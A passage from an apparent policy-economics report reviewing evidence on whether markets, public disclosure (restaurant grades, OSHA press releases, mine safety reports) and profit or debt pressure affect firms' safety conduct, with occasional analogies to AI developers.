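The researchers then compared Switzerland with China. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2014), a Tinbergen Institute summary that accompanied a seminar on the work, reports that Swiss and Chinese participants showed equal concern for others when they made decisions outside a market. Yet the cheap, harmful product was significantly more common in the Chinese markets. An AI developer therefore cannot infer how its customers will behave from how much they care about strangers.

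In both countries, buyers in the market showed less concern for the third party than people making a comparable decision alone, though the gap was much smaller in Switzerland. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir cite this study as a reason not to generalize from their own finding that the market made no difference. In a similar laboratory market, Bartling, Valero and Weber varied how much money buyers had and found that those with more money spent a larger share of it on responsible products. If that holds outside the laboratory, a company's good conduct may earn it less when its customers are short of money.

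### Fair-trade coffee in American shops

People in a laboratory know that researchers are watching them, and may behave better than they would in a shop. What people say in surveys may also differ from what they buy. In a 2006 survey, over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound more for fair-trade coffee, which guarantees farmers a minimum price, and more than half said they would pay a dollar more. But Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015) point out in *The Socially Conscious Consumer?* that the market for goods made under fair working conditions is small, even though shoppers say they care deeply.

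*Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* reports two experiments that Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira ran in 26 stores of a large US grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. They used the two best-selling fair-trade coffees that the stores sold loose from bins. For four weeks, half the stores put a fair-trade label on the bins, and the other half put up a label of the same size and colour with only the brand name. The stores then swapped labels for another four weeks. The swap let the researchers compare each store's sales under both labels, and the brand-name label let them separate the effect of the fair-trade message from that of an eye-catching label.

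The fair-trade label increased sales of the two coffees by 8% in a simple comparison and by about 10% in a fuller model of how shoppers choose between coffees. Some of the extra sales replaced sales of other coffees on the same shelves. Sales of an unlabelled dark roast fell by about 9%, and total sales of loose coffee rose by only 1.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One company supplied all the loose coffee, so neither the supplier nor the shop clearly gained much.

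Suppose a label raises a seller's sales from 100 to 110 pounds a week, at a price of $12 and a gross profit of $3 a pound. The seller makes more money only if treating farmers better adds less than 27 cents a pound to its costs, or about 2% of the price. Fair-trade farmers received 20 cents a pound above the market price, so the label might just pay for itself. A change that raised costs by 60 cents a pound, or 5% of the price, would lose money unless shoppers also accepted a higher price.

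The second experiment tested whether shoppers would pay more for fair trade coffee. The researchers raised the price of both coffees by a dollar a pound in half the stores at a time, with a label explaining that the extra money supported fair trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee, normally $11.99, barely changed, although the estimate is imprecise and is also consistent with a fall of 13% or a rise of 17%. Judging from the chain's past promotions, a price increase of that size would normally have cut sales by about a third. Sales of the cheaper coffee, normally $10.99, fell by more than 30%, and many of its buyers apparently switched to the only other coffee that still cost $10.99. Sales of the two coffees together fell by about 17%.

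Some customers will therefore pay more to benefit strangers, but a company that sells mainly on price may lose a large part of its business if it passes on the cost. Even the willing customers needed a label they could trust, because shoppers cannot tell from the product whether a farmer received a fair price. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore stress the role of an independent organization that inspects the farms and licenses the label. Without one, a competitor could make the same claim without paying farmers any more.

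### What workers will accept

A company with a good reputation may also be able to hire people for less. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested this by recruiting workers for a fictitious company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for short online tasks, and for a real start-up on Elance, a site for freelancers. She told some workers about the employer's social responsibility, and they asked for less pay than the others.

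Burbano's wage savings overstate the benefit to an employer if its workers also put in less effort. List and Momeni hired more than 3,000 workers for another field experiment, *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, and found that 20% more of them shirked their main task when the firm presented itself as socially responsible. Some may have felt that working for a good company entitled them to work less hard, much as one generous choice may have excused a selfish one in Zurich.

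These results are a poor guide to how staff at AI companies would behave. A freelancer who bids for a short job gives up a few dollars at most, while an AI researcher who leaves over a safety dispute may give up shares worth millions. She also knows far more about her employer's conduct than an online applicant could, and may have joined because of the company's stated purpose. Small experiments cannot establish whether such people would give up that much money to avoid harming strangers, and few experimenters could afford to run a study with stakes that large.

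### What people will pay for in an AI product

Recent experiments have measured what AI users would pay to protect themselves. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants. Six times, each person chose between two imaginary subscription plans or rejected both. The plans differed in price and in how the company treated its users, and Zou used the choices to calculate the extra amount people would pay for each protection. They would pay the most, $11.20 a month, to stop other people from reading their conversations, and less to avoid sponsored answers or to stop the company from training its model on what they wrote.

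Nobody had to pay these amounts, and the coffee surveys show that people can be generous when the money is hypothetical. Zou's calculation also leaves out cases in which people rejected both plans, so it describes how people trade price against privacy once they have decided to take a plan. *Demand for Conversational AI*, by Ash, Capozza and Galletta, likewise found that privacy affected demand when 1,989 Americans evaluated hypothetical AI services.

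*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) offers firmer evidence that people will pay for their own safety. Participants who could use a personalized AI service bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. Their average bid was close to the optimal amount, given what a leak would cost them. Those who chose personalization bid more than theory predicted, although their willingness to share data might suggest that they cared less about privacy.

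A developer that protects its users' data may therefore recover some of the cost from them, which fits the share-price evidence on harm to customers. Preventing misuse is different, because someone who pays for a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack is mostly protecting other people. The coffee experiment suggests that some buyers would pay a little for that if they could tell which model was safer. But the researchers in the privacy experiment could promise that no leak would occur, and no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse its model. Buyers might pay much less to partly reduce a risk that they cannot observe and that falls mainly on strangers.

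## What firms change when their conduct is published

Buyers cannot pay extra for precautions they cannot see, so a firm may gain little by taking them. Governments often have this information from inspecting restaurants, factories and mines. When a government starts publishing its inspection records, researchers can test whether firms behave better because they expect exposure. They cannot test this with share prices, which show only what a firm loses after it is caught. The studies below rely on natural experiments, in which a change in rules or circumstances affects some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to their conduct, so researchers can compare the two groups.

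### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and from 16 January 1998 inspectors issued a card after every visit. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, and restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their score. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers rarely saw the results. The county did not fine restaurants for poor hygiene and closed them only in extreme cases, so any improvement after 1998 was probably due more to customers than to penalties.

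In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared each restaurant's scores before and after the cards arrived. To study revenue, they could also compare restaurants that had a card with those still waiting for their next inspection. Inspectors came at random times, so restaurants got their cards in random order.

The average score rose from about 75 to 90 over three years, but most of the rise came from two changes in how inspectors awarded points. Jin and Leslie attribute an increase of 4.4 points, or 5.3%, to compulsory display. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

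The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A brought in roughly $13,000 more than a B. An owner who keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar after paying for food and staff would gain almost $4,000 a year from the better grade. She could therefore justify spending up to that much on hygiene to get an A, whereas the same spending would have earned her nothing before 1998.

Some cities in the county initially let restaurants choose whether to display their grade cards. Scores rose there too, by 3.25 points, but revenue did not differ significantly between grades. Jin and Leslie suggest that a restaurant with a B could keep its card out of the window and let customers assume it had not been inspected yet. The higher scores are weak evidence that voluntary disclosure works, because many owners may have cleaned up in the expectation that display would become compulsory.

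### Whether fewer people fell ill

Lenient inspectors may explain part of the rise in scores. After the cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A, probably because inspectors overlooked a fault when a restaurant was a point or two short. Jin and Leslie therefore looked separately at faults that an inspector would find hard to ignore, such as poor ventilation or damaged walls. Deductions for these fell by 19%, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

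They also estimated that compulsory cards reduced hospital admissions by 20% for illnesses that people usually catch from food, using the rest of California and other digestive illnesses as comparisons. Officials elsewhere found this persuasive. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that people cited the result in 61% of the debates they found over whether to adopt restaurant grades.

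The same three researchers showed that the result was probably a coincidence. They extended the hospital records from 5 years to 26 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California just before the original study began. Cases peaked around 1994 and were already falling when grading began. In 1998 reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, they found the same apparent effect.

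Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, accepted that admissions in Los Angeles had not fallen significantly more than in the rest of Southern California. They suggested the grades might have improved hygiene in the surrounding counties as well. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and inspectors needed months to reach the 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles alone, yet the apparent effect showed up across the whole region within the first quarter of 1998. Investigators had traced the outbreak mainly to a single large egg ranch, and the much stricter safety rules that egg producers had since adopted better explain the decline.

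Later evidence from New York City is more favourable to grading. The Food Safety News article *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that Firestone and Hedberg found salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after the city introduced grades. But this study also compares a city with the state around it, so a local outbreak could distort its results in the same way. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the Los Angeles scores or revenues, so there is still evidence that customers rewarded good grades and that restaurants responded. The benefit to public health in Los Angeles remains unproven.

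### Chains and franchisees

About a quarter of Los Angeles restaurants already had A-standard hygiene before the cards, when they had no obvious way to profit from it. In a second study, *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), Jin and Leslie asked whether reputation could explain this. A customer who falls ill at one branch of a chain may avoid all the others, so a chain has more to lose from a dirty kitchen than an independent restaurant. A franchisee, who owns a branch and runs it under the chain's name, loses only the business at that branch. Franchisees can therefore save money on cleaning and rely on the other branches to maintain the chain's reputation.

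Before the cards, company-owned branches of chains scored 3.7 points higher than similar independent restaurants in the same area, and franchised branches scored 0.6 points lower than company-owned ones. The cards then let customers see each restaurant's own record, which made the shared name less important. Independents improved by 3.9 points more than company-owned branches, and franchised branches by 1.1 points more. At Burger King, franchised branches had trailed company-owned ones by 4.89 points, and the gap shrank to 0.1. Differences in cost are unlikely to explain these gaps within chains, since two branches of the same chain should pay about the same to keep a kitchen clean.

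The evidence on franchisees is weaker than that on chains. The gap between franchised and company-owned branches is small on average, and it was not significant in one of the stricter tests. When twenty branches passed from the company to franchisees before the cards were introduced, their average score rose from 78.9 to 83.2, although the theory predicts a fall. This may be because new owners start by making improvements.

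If Jin and Leslie are right, an industry with a collective reputation has a harder problem than a restaurant chain, because each company is like a franchisee but the industry usually has no head office to inspect its members. Publishing a separate record for each company lets customers punish a careless one without abandoning the others.

### Naming employers that break safety rules

A regulator can also publicize only the worst offenders. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, began issuing a press release whenever a workplace's violations led to a fine of at least $40,000. OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications (Safety+Health, *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, 2020). A workplace fined $41,000 had probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first appeared in a press release. The economist Matthew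 Johnson used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) to test how other employers responded to the publicity.

After OSHA issued a press release about one company's violations, nearby companies complied much better with the rules, and their workers suffered fewer injuries. Violations fell by 73% at other companies within about three miles, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. An ordinary inspection, by comparison, reduces violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release does.

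The figure is high because one release reaches many employers. Johnson told Safety+Health that about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry take place within 31 miles after a release. If an ordinary inspection cuts violations at one workplace by 48%, 210 inspections have the same total effect as cutting violations by about a third at each of 311 workplaces. The figure therefore depends heavily on how far the effect spreads, and Johnson acknowledged that the calculation rested on some assumptions.

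Researchers can count violations only at workplaces that OSHA inspects, and a press release might change which workplaces those are. Johnson's *Online Appendix* examines this problem formally. If a release encouraged workers elsewhere to report their employers, for example, inspectors would visit more of the dangerous workplaces, and the study would understate the improvement. The study would overstate the improvement if inspectors instead visited safer workplaces after a release.

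Employers may have feared their workers more than the embarrassment. According to the Association's summary, companies made changes only where they faced a threat of union action. Fear of fines cannot easily explain this pattern, because it would have affected employers whether or not unions were strong. The workers whom unsafe conditions injure also deal directly with their employer, and can put pressure on it by organizing, striking or leaving. So the result gives little reason to think that bad publicity alone would protect people outside the company.

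### Moving a record to where people will see it

The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already public, so the law offers a test of whether publicity matters even when it reveals nothing new.

Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not. Karen Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* summarizes the working paper, which covered 151 registered owners. In the mines subject to the rule, safety citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% relative to other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Productivity also fell, so the owners probably lost some output by making their mines safer.

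Share prices and mutual fund holdings suggest that investors had become more aware of safety problems. An earlier draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value when they disclosed an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue for the most urgent hazards. But registered companies differ from other mine owners in ways besides their reporting duties, so some of the improvement could have another cause.

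An experiment with restaurant hygiene scores in San Francisco also suggests that placement matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp began showing the city's scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst offenders reduced those intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning. A company can therefore lose very little by publishing a damaging fact where few customers or investors will look.

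### Improving the measure instead of the conduct

Publication can also make matters worse. Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied report cards on heart surgery. Ho and colleagues summarize the paper as concluding that the report cards reduced social welfare because of how hospitals selected patients. A hospital can lower its published death rate by operating more skilfully or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

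Suppose a hospital operates on 100 patients a year. Eighty have a 1% risk of dying in surgery and 20 have a 10% risk, so the hospital can expect 2.8 deaths, a rate of 2.8%. If it turns away ten of the sicker patients, it can expect 1.8 deaths among the remaining 90, and its rate falls to 2%. But if those ten people have a 20% risk of dying without the operation, we would expect two of them to die instead of one. Total expected deaths rise from 2.8 to 3.8, while the hospital's published death rate improves.

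The publisher of the death rates can try to correct for this by comparing each hospital's deaths with the number predicted from its patients' medical records. That removes the incentive to avoid patients whose records show that they are sick. But surgeons usually know more than the publisher does, and hospitals still have a reason to avoid a patient who looks frailer than her records suggest, because they get no allowance for the extra risk.

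Restaurants cannot choose their customers in this way, but the Los Angeles scoring system offered other shortcuts. Inspectors deducted five points for food at the wrong temperature, five for badly washed utensils and two for a dirty toilet. A restaurant with all three faults scored 88 and received a B. Cleaning the toilet alone would raise its score to 90 and earn it an A. Customers saw only the letter, so the restaurant then had no reason to fix the food temperature or the utensils.

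Restaurant grades can also give owners less reason to improve when inspectors are too generous or inconsistent. The Transparency Policy Project, which reviews disclosure policies, reports that Daniel Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. A careful owner gains nothing from an A if nearly every restaurant gets one. And when the grade depends on which inspector visits, she may do better to hope for a lenient one than to buy a new refrigerator.

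A profit-seeking firm will choose the cheapest way to improve its published record. Publication therefore improves conduct only where better conduct, such as cleaning a kitchen, costs less than getting around the measure. Independent inspectors make false reporting harder, but they would not have stopped the hospitals, which could change which patients they treated and so lower their death rates without misreporting them.

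### Rare and severe accidents

The restaurants, workplaces and mines shared several advantages. People could understand a letter grade or a large fine at a glance, and government inspectors, rather than the firms, produced the information. Customers, workers and investors could respond by eating elsewhere, organizing or selling their shares. Faults were also common enough for an inspector to find some on an ordinary visit, so a firm's record gave some indication of how well its managers ran it.

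This last advantage disappears when accidents are rare. Suppose a careful chemical plant has a 1% chance of a major explosion each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. The chance of avoiding an explosion for ten years is 90% for the careful plant and 82% for the careless one. If someone initially thinks a plant is equally likely to be either kind, ten years without an explosion should raise their estimate that it is careful from 50% to only about 53%. A careless plant can therefore keep a good reputation for decades, and bad luck can ruin the reputation of a careful one.

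Even food poisoning varies too much for this kind of comparison. Ho and colleagues had planned to use hospital admissions to measure the effect of restaurant grades in a randomized trial around Seattle, but found that they would struggle to detect even a 20% reduction. In an earlier summary of their work, they explained that a few outbreaks cause the vast majority of admissions. Los Angeles County had between 309 and 431 food-related admissions a year, far more events than any single plant or company will have.

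A regulator can publish what firms do to prevent accidents instead of waiting for accidents to happen. Restaurant grades work this way, since inspectors check the temperature of the food instead of counting the customers who fall ill. But someone has to know which precautions matter. If accidents are frequent, researchers can check whether firms with better scores have fewer of them. They cannot do this for a disaster that happens once in decades or has never happened, so a firm may earn a high grade for precautions that would not prevent it. A mine, for example, could reduce ordinary injuries with better gloves and boots but do nothing about the methane that might kill everyone underground. Safety scorecards for AI companies have this problem when they grade precautions against catastrophes that have not yet happened.

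Many of the likely victims of a rare disaster are third parties who don't do business with the firm, so they may also have little power to act on its published safety grade. A family living beside a chemical plant could use an accurate grade mainly to persuade a regulator or a court to intervene.

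## What managers do when profits are under pressure

Making a product safer, by slowing a production line or postponing a launch, usually reduces profit immediately, while the benefit to the company's reputation may take years to appear. Managers who are short of profit this quarter can therefore raise it by cutting spending that protects the company later, and many admit that they would.

### What financial executives admit

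Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed financial executives at 401 companies, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed 20 more. The main results come from the 312 respondents confirmed to work for listed companies. Graham and colleagues asked them what their company might do, within the accounting rules, if a quarter was nearly over and profit would probably miss its target. Of these executives, 79.9% agreed that their company might cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% agreed that it might delay a new project, even if this slightly reduced the company's value. Only 7.9% agreed that it might change an accounting assumption.

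Another question described a project that would return 16% a year to a company whose capital cost it 12%, so it was worth doing. On average, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still exactly match analysts' profit forecast, and at 59% if the project would push profit 10 cents a share below it. The loss from turning down such a project depends on how long it lasts. If the company would invest $100 million and get back $116 million a year later, that payment is worth about $103.6 million today, so the company would lose about $3.6 million by turning the project down. If the project instead paid $16 million every year forever, the loss would be about $33 million.

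Of the executives, 78% would sacrifice some value to make reported profits smoother, though 52% said the sacrifice would be small and only 2% said it would be large. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, a later article by the same three researchers, claimed that companies trying to hit profit targets had destroyed more value than the high-profile frauds of the time, but that is hard to establish from answers like "small" and "moderate".

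Most of the executives were trying to protect a reputation. Meeting targets builds credibility with investors, according to 86.3% of them, and 77.4% said that it helps managers' own standing. One explained, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." So companies do give up profit for reputation, but here they want investors to see their earnings as predictable, and one way to achieve that is to put off maintenance. Investors also react much faster than anyone who depends on the maintenance. When eBay missed a forecast by one cent a share in 2004, its share price fell by 22%, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

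Only about one in ten of the executives who received the survey answered it, and they may not be typical. They may also have repeated what they learned in business school or misjudged what they would do. Graham and colleagues suspect that the true figures are higher, since few managers like to admit harming their own company. But the survey came after the Enron scandal, when executives may have found it easier to admit to cutting budgets than to adjusting the accounts. It also grouped maintenance with research and advertising, so it doesn't show how many executives would cut maintenance specifically, and injury records are a better guide to whether safety suffers.

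### Injuries when a forecast is within reach

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) matched injury records from American workplaces with their owners' profits and analysts' forecasts of those profits. It used 35,350 yearly records from 868 firms between 2002 and 2011, according to an account reposted by Metroforensics (2017). If managers cut corners to reach a forecast, injuries should be most common at firms that barely reached it.

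About one worker in 24 was injured each year at firms that met or barely beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably (OHS Insider, *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*). That difference amounts to about 46 more injuries a year at a firm with 10,000 workers. After Caskey and Ozel allowed for other differences between firms, the injury rate was still 5–15% higher.

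Among firms that just reached their forecasts, injuries were higher at those that had cut discretionary spending and those where workers were producing more. Safety training costs money this quarter, and people who work faster or longer hours have more accidents. The link was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at firms with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Injuries cost employers more in all of these settings, so the pattern is consistent with managers weighing that cost against the value of hitting the target. Johnson's study of safety press releases likewise found that employers improved only where they faced a threat of union action.

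However, firms that just meet a forecast are not a random sample. A factory rushing to fill a surge of orders might have more accidents and also just meet its forecast, without anyone cutting corners to meet it. Such surges would not easily explain why the link is weaker where injuries cost more, but the study cannot rule them out.

Airlines show a similar pattern. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that, among 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's goal. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that profits were above or below the goal. Small cost cuts can determine whether an airline meets its goal only when its profits are already close to it.

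Attention from the stock market may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at firms that more analysts followed, especially where internal oversight was weak and few workers belonged to unions. Managers at these firms were also more likely to discuss safety when they presented their results. Analysts may therefore restrain careless managers in general, even if managers are tempted to take risks when a forecast is just within reach.

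### When money is short

A company may also neglect safety because it cannot pay for it. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) tested this in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, using injury records from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt relative to its assets rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely firms differ, its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average. Injuries bad enough to keep someone off work rose by slightly more. This is a larger effect than earlier researchers had found for safety inspections that led to fines.

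Debt might not cause the injuries, because badly run firms may both borrow too much and injure more people. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash some firms had, for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the price of oil. For each event, they compared workplaces at affected firms with similar workplaces at other firms. Firms that gained cash had fewer injuries and firms that lost it had more, particularly if they were already deep in debt. The results imply that raising a firm's cash flow by one standard deviation would cut its injury rate by roughly 8–12%. Each result could have another explanation, but the three events affected largely different firms, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to account for all three results.

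Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a firm's value was 6.1% lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher. If injuries caused the difference, perhaps through higher wages and more frequent work stoppages, then skimping on safety cost even shareholders money. Firms may have skimped because they could not raise the money for safety investments that would have paid off later. But poor management could again explain both the lower value and the higher injury rate, and Cohn and Wardlaw do not claim to have ruled this out.

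In the airline industry, a shortage of money puts customers at risk as well as workers. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profits, so that the cost of a crash could not distort the result. When an airline's operating margin (its profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) was 7.6 percentage points higher, it could expect 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

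This estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The effect was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself in better and worse years, which suggests that differences in management between airlines do not fully explain it. The effect was strongest for the smaller airlines in the sample, while profits had no clear effect on accidents at the largest. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airline safety, may have supervised them more closely. If supervision is the explanation, a regulator can keep a company's finances from affecting its safety.

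Rose's results conflict with those reported by BYU News on airlines in serious financial trouble. Rose's estimates imply that an airline is most dangerous at that point, while the later study found that airlines were safer when profits fell far below their goal. The studies cover different airlines in mostly different decades, and nobody has clearly resolved the disagreement.

Higher prices can make a company less safe, even though they give it more money to spend on safety. When the price of a metal rises, the mines that produce it lose more income whenever they stop work. Suppose an inspection stops production for an hour, and the mine produces 10 fewer tonnes of ore as a result. If the mine makes a profit of $50 on each tonne, the inspection costs it $500. If the price rises by $50 a tonne, the same inspection costs $1,000. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues,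 2022) found that higher metal prices substantially increased both injuries and violations of safety rules at American mines. When mines received extra cash without any change in the value of their output, injuries fell.

An AI developer with plenty of investors' money and fast-growing sales is in much the same position as a mine when prices are high. It can easily afford more testing, but each week of delay costs it more than in a slow market.

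### What customers reward

Economists usually expect competition to help customers, and it does so even when they want something illegal. Where the law requires cars to pass an emissions test, private garages often do the testing. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, while everyone who breathes the air benefits from a strict test. The driver chooses the garage, so a garage that applies the rules honestly risks losing business to one that doesn't.

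Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of their customers' cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. The risk of losing customers helps explain the higher pass rate, because a garage with no rivals nearby can fail a car and still expect its owner back next year. Bennett and colleagues argue that the problem is worse where garages cannot easily compete on price, since leniency is one of the few other things they can offer.

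Tighter emissions standards may not help much if the garages that test cars are lenient. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied what happened when a state lowered the amount of pollution it allowed. More than half of the cars that should now have been at risk of failing passed immediately. Owners could hardly have repaired so many cars so quickly, so garages had probably adjusted the results.

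A lenient garage may have an excellent reputation among its customers, and it gets extra business because they trust it to do what they want. In the event studies, companies lost little when they harmed third parties, but here they gain by it. AI developers could face the same incentive if customers prefer a model that accepts more requests, including some that endanger other people. Stronger competition would then make developers less careful, even if every customer knew exactly what each model would do.

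### Who owns the company

In the executive survey, private companies were slightly more willing than listed ones to cut spending or delay projects to meet a target, so impatient shareholders may not be the main reason companies cut corners. At the 46 private companies that answered, 86.4% of executives would cut discretionary spending and 59.1% would delay a project. Private companies worried more about their lenders, with 69.6% saying that meeting targets helped them avoid breaking the conditions of their loans, compared with 26.5% of listed companies. Pressure from lenders can also affect safety, since *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became more dangerous after companies broke such conditions and their creditors gained more control.

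Data on investment are less favourable to listed companies. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American firms with private firms of similar size in the same industries. The private firms invested more and responded more strongly when their opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react sharply to news about profits, which suggests that listed firms were holding back to protect their reported earnings. But owners often run private firms themselves, which may explain part of the difference. The study also measured investment in general, and firms that invest more do not necessarily operate more safely.

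Studies have found both benefits and harms from private-equity ownership. Private-equity funds buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that workplace injury rates fell after such funds bought companies, and argued that leaving the stock market had relieved managers of short-term pressure. But Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, found that short-stay patients in American nursing homes were about a tenth more likely to die if a private-equity fund owned the home. Sicker patients might have chosen different homes, but people also tend to pick one nearby, so the researchers compared patients who lived closer to a private-equity home with those who lived closer to another home.

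The difference may arise because factory workers notice worsening safety more easily than nursing home patients do. Workers see the hazards every day and can demand higher pay or leave, so the incentive to raise profits could lead a factory to improve safety. Frail patients cannot easily judge whether a home has enough nurses, and a government programme pays for much of their care. The same incentive could therefore lead the owner to spend less on staff, since this would not reduce income much even if safety suffered.

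Charitable foundations, which do not exist mainly to make money, control several of Denmark's largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Such a foundation normally cannot sell out to a hostile buyer and has no personal owners waiting for dividends, so the company's managers can plan further ahead. *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (Børsting and Thomsen, 2017) found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark had better reputations than others and kept their workers for longer. But founders tend to leave a company to a foundation when it is already successful and they care about its future, so the company might have behaved well under another owner. Good treatment of workers is also only indirect evidence of how a company would treat strangers.

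Even less is known about public benefit corporations, a legal form that some frontier developers have adopted. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, introduced it in 2013. Directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. This protects directors who give up some profit for safety, but does little to force them to. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors struck the balance, so people the company has harmed cannot. Few public benefit corporations have been large and publicly traded for long, so researchers have had little chance to test whether the form changes what directors do when safety is expensive.

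### Whether investors are too impatient

Some scholars think complaints about short-termism are greatly exaggerated. Steven Kaplan (2018), in *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, points out that critics have been making these complaints for decades. If companies had neglected their future all that time, their profits should have suffered by now, but American corporate profits have been high. The law professor Mark Roe (2018), in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact*, adds that research spending has not collapsed as the critics would predict. Investors have also valued companies such as Amazon very highly despite years of little or no profit, which they would not do if they cared only about the next quarter.

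These are good arguments against the claim that the stock market makes companies in general neglect the future. They are weaker against the evidence on safety, partly because national figures are too coarse to show the harm. A firm that has 10% more injuries in the years when it barely reaches its forecast may harm many people without any visible effect on corporate profits. Most of the surveyed executives who would sacrifice value described the sacrifice as small, so the survey is compatible with Kaplan's figures.

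Only some of this behaviour is short-termism in the strict sense, since most of the safety results would hold even if investors were perfectly patient. A garage owner who passes a polluting car may be thinking decades ahead, because lenient testing keeps customers coming back. A mine that works faster when prices are high may be maximizing its long-run value, and an indebted factory may have no money for repairs. Even cutting maintenance to meet a forecast can be in shareholders' interests if missing the forecast would damage the share price enough, as many of the executives believed it would.

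High valuations for loss-making companies show that investors will wait for profits they expect to receive. They might therefore pay for precautions that protect a company's customers, but they have much less reason to pay for precautions that protect only third parties.

Investors who are willing to wait for profit may still want fast growth. In the earlier example, the company's reputation brought in an extra 10 million a year, growing at 5%, and was worth 200 million at a discount rate of 10%. If a delay led investors to expect growth of 4% instead, that value would fall to about 167 million, a loss equal to more than three years of the extra income. Managers of a fast-growing company may therefore feel as much pressure to launch on time as other managers feel to meet a profit forecast.

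## Boycotts, campaigns and pressure on whole industries

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished in 1970 between exit, which means taking one's business elsewhere, and voice, which means complaining. If customers leave without complaining, managers may see sales fall without knowing why. Third parties have no business to take elsewhere, so they have only voice, and their campaigns work largely by persuading customers, investors, workers or officials to act for them.

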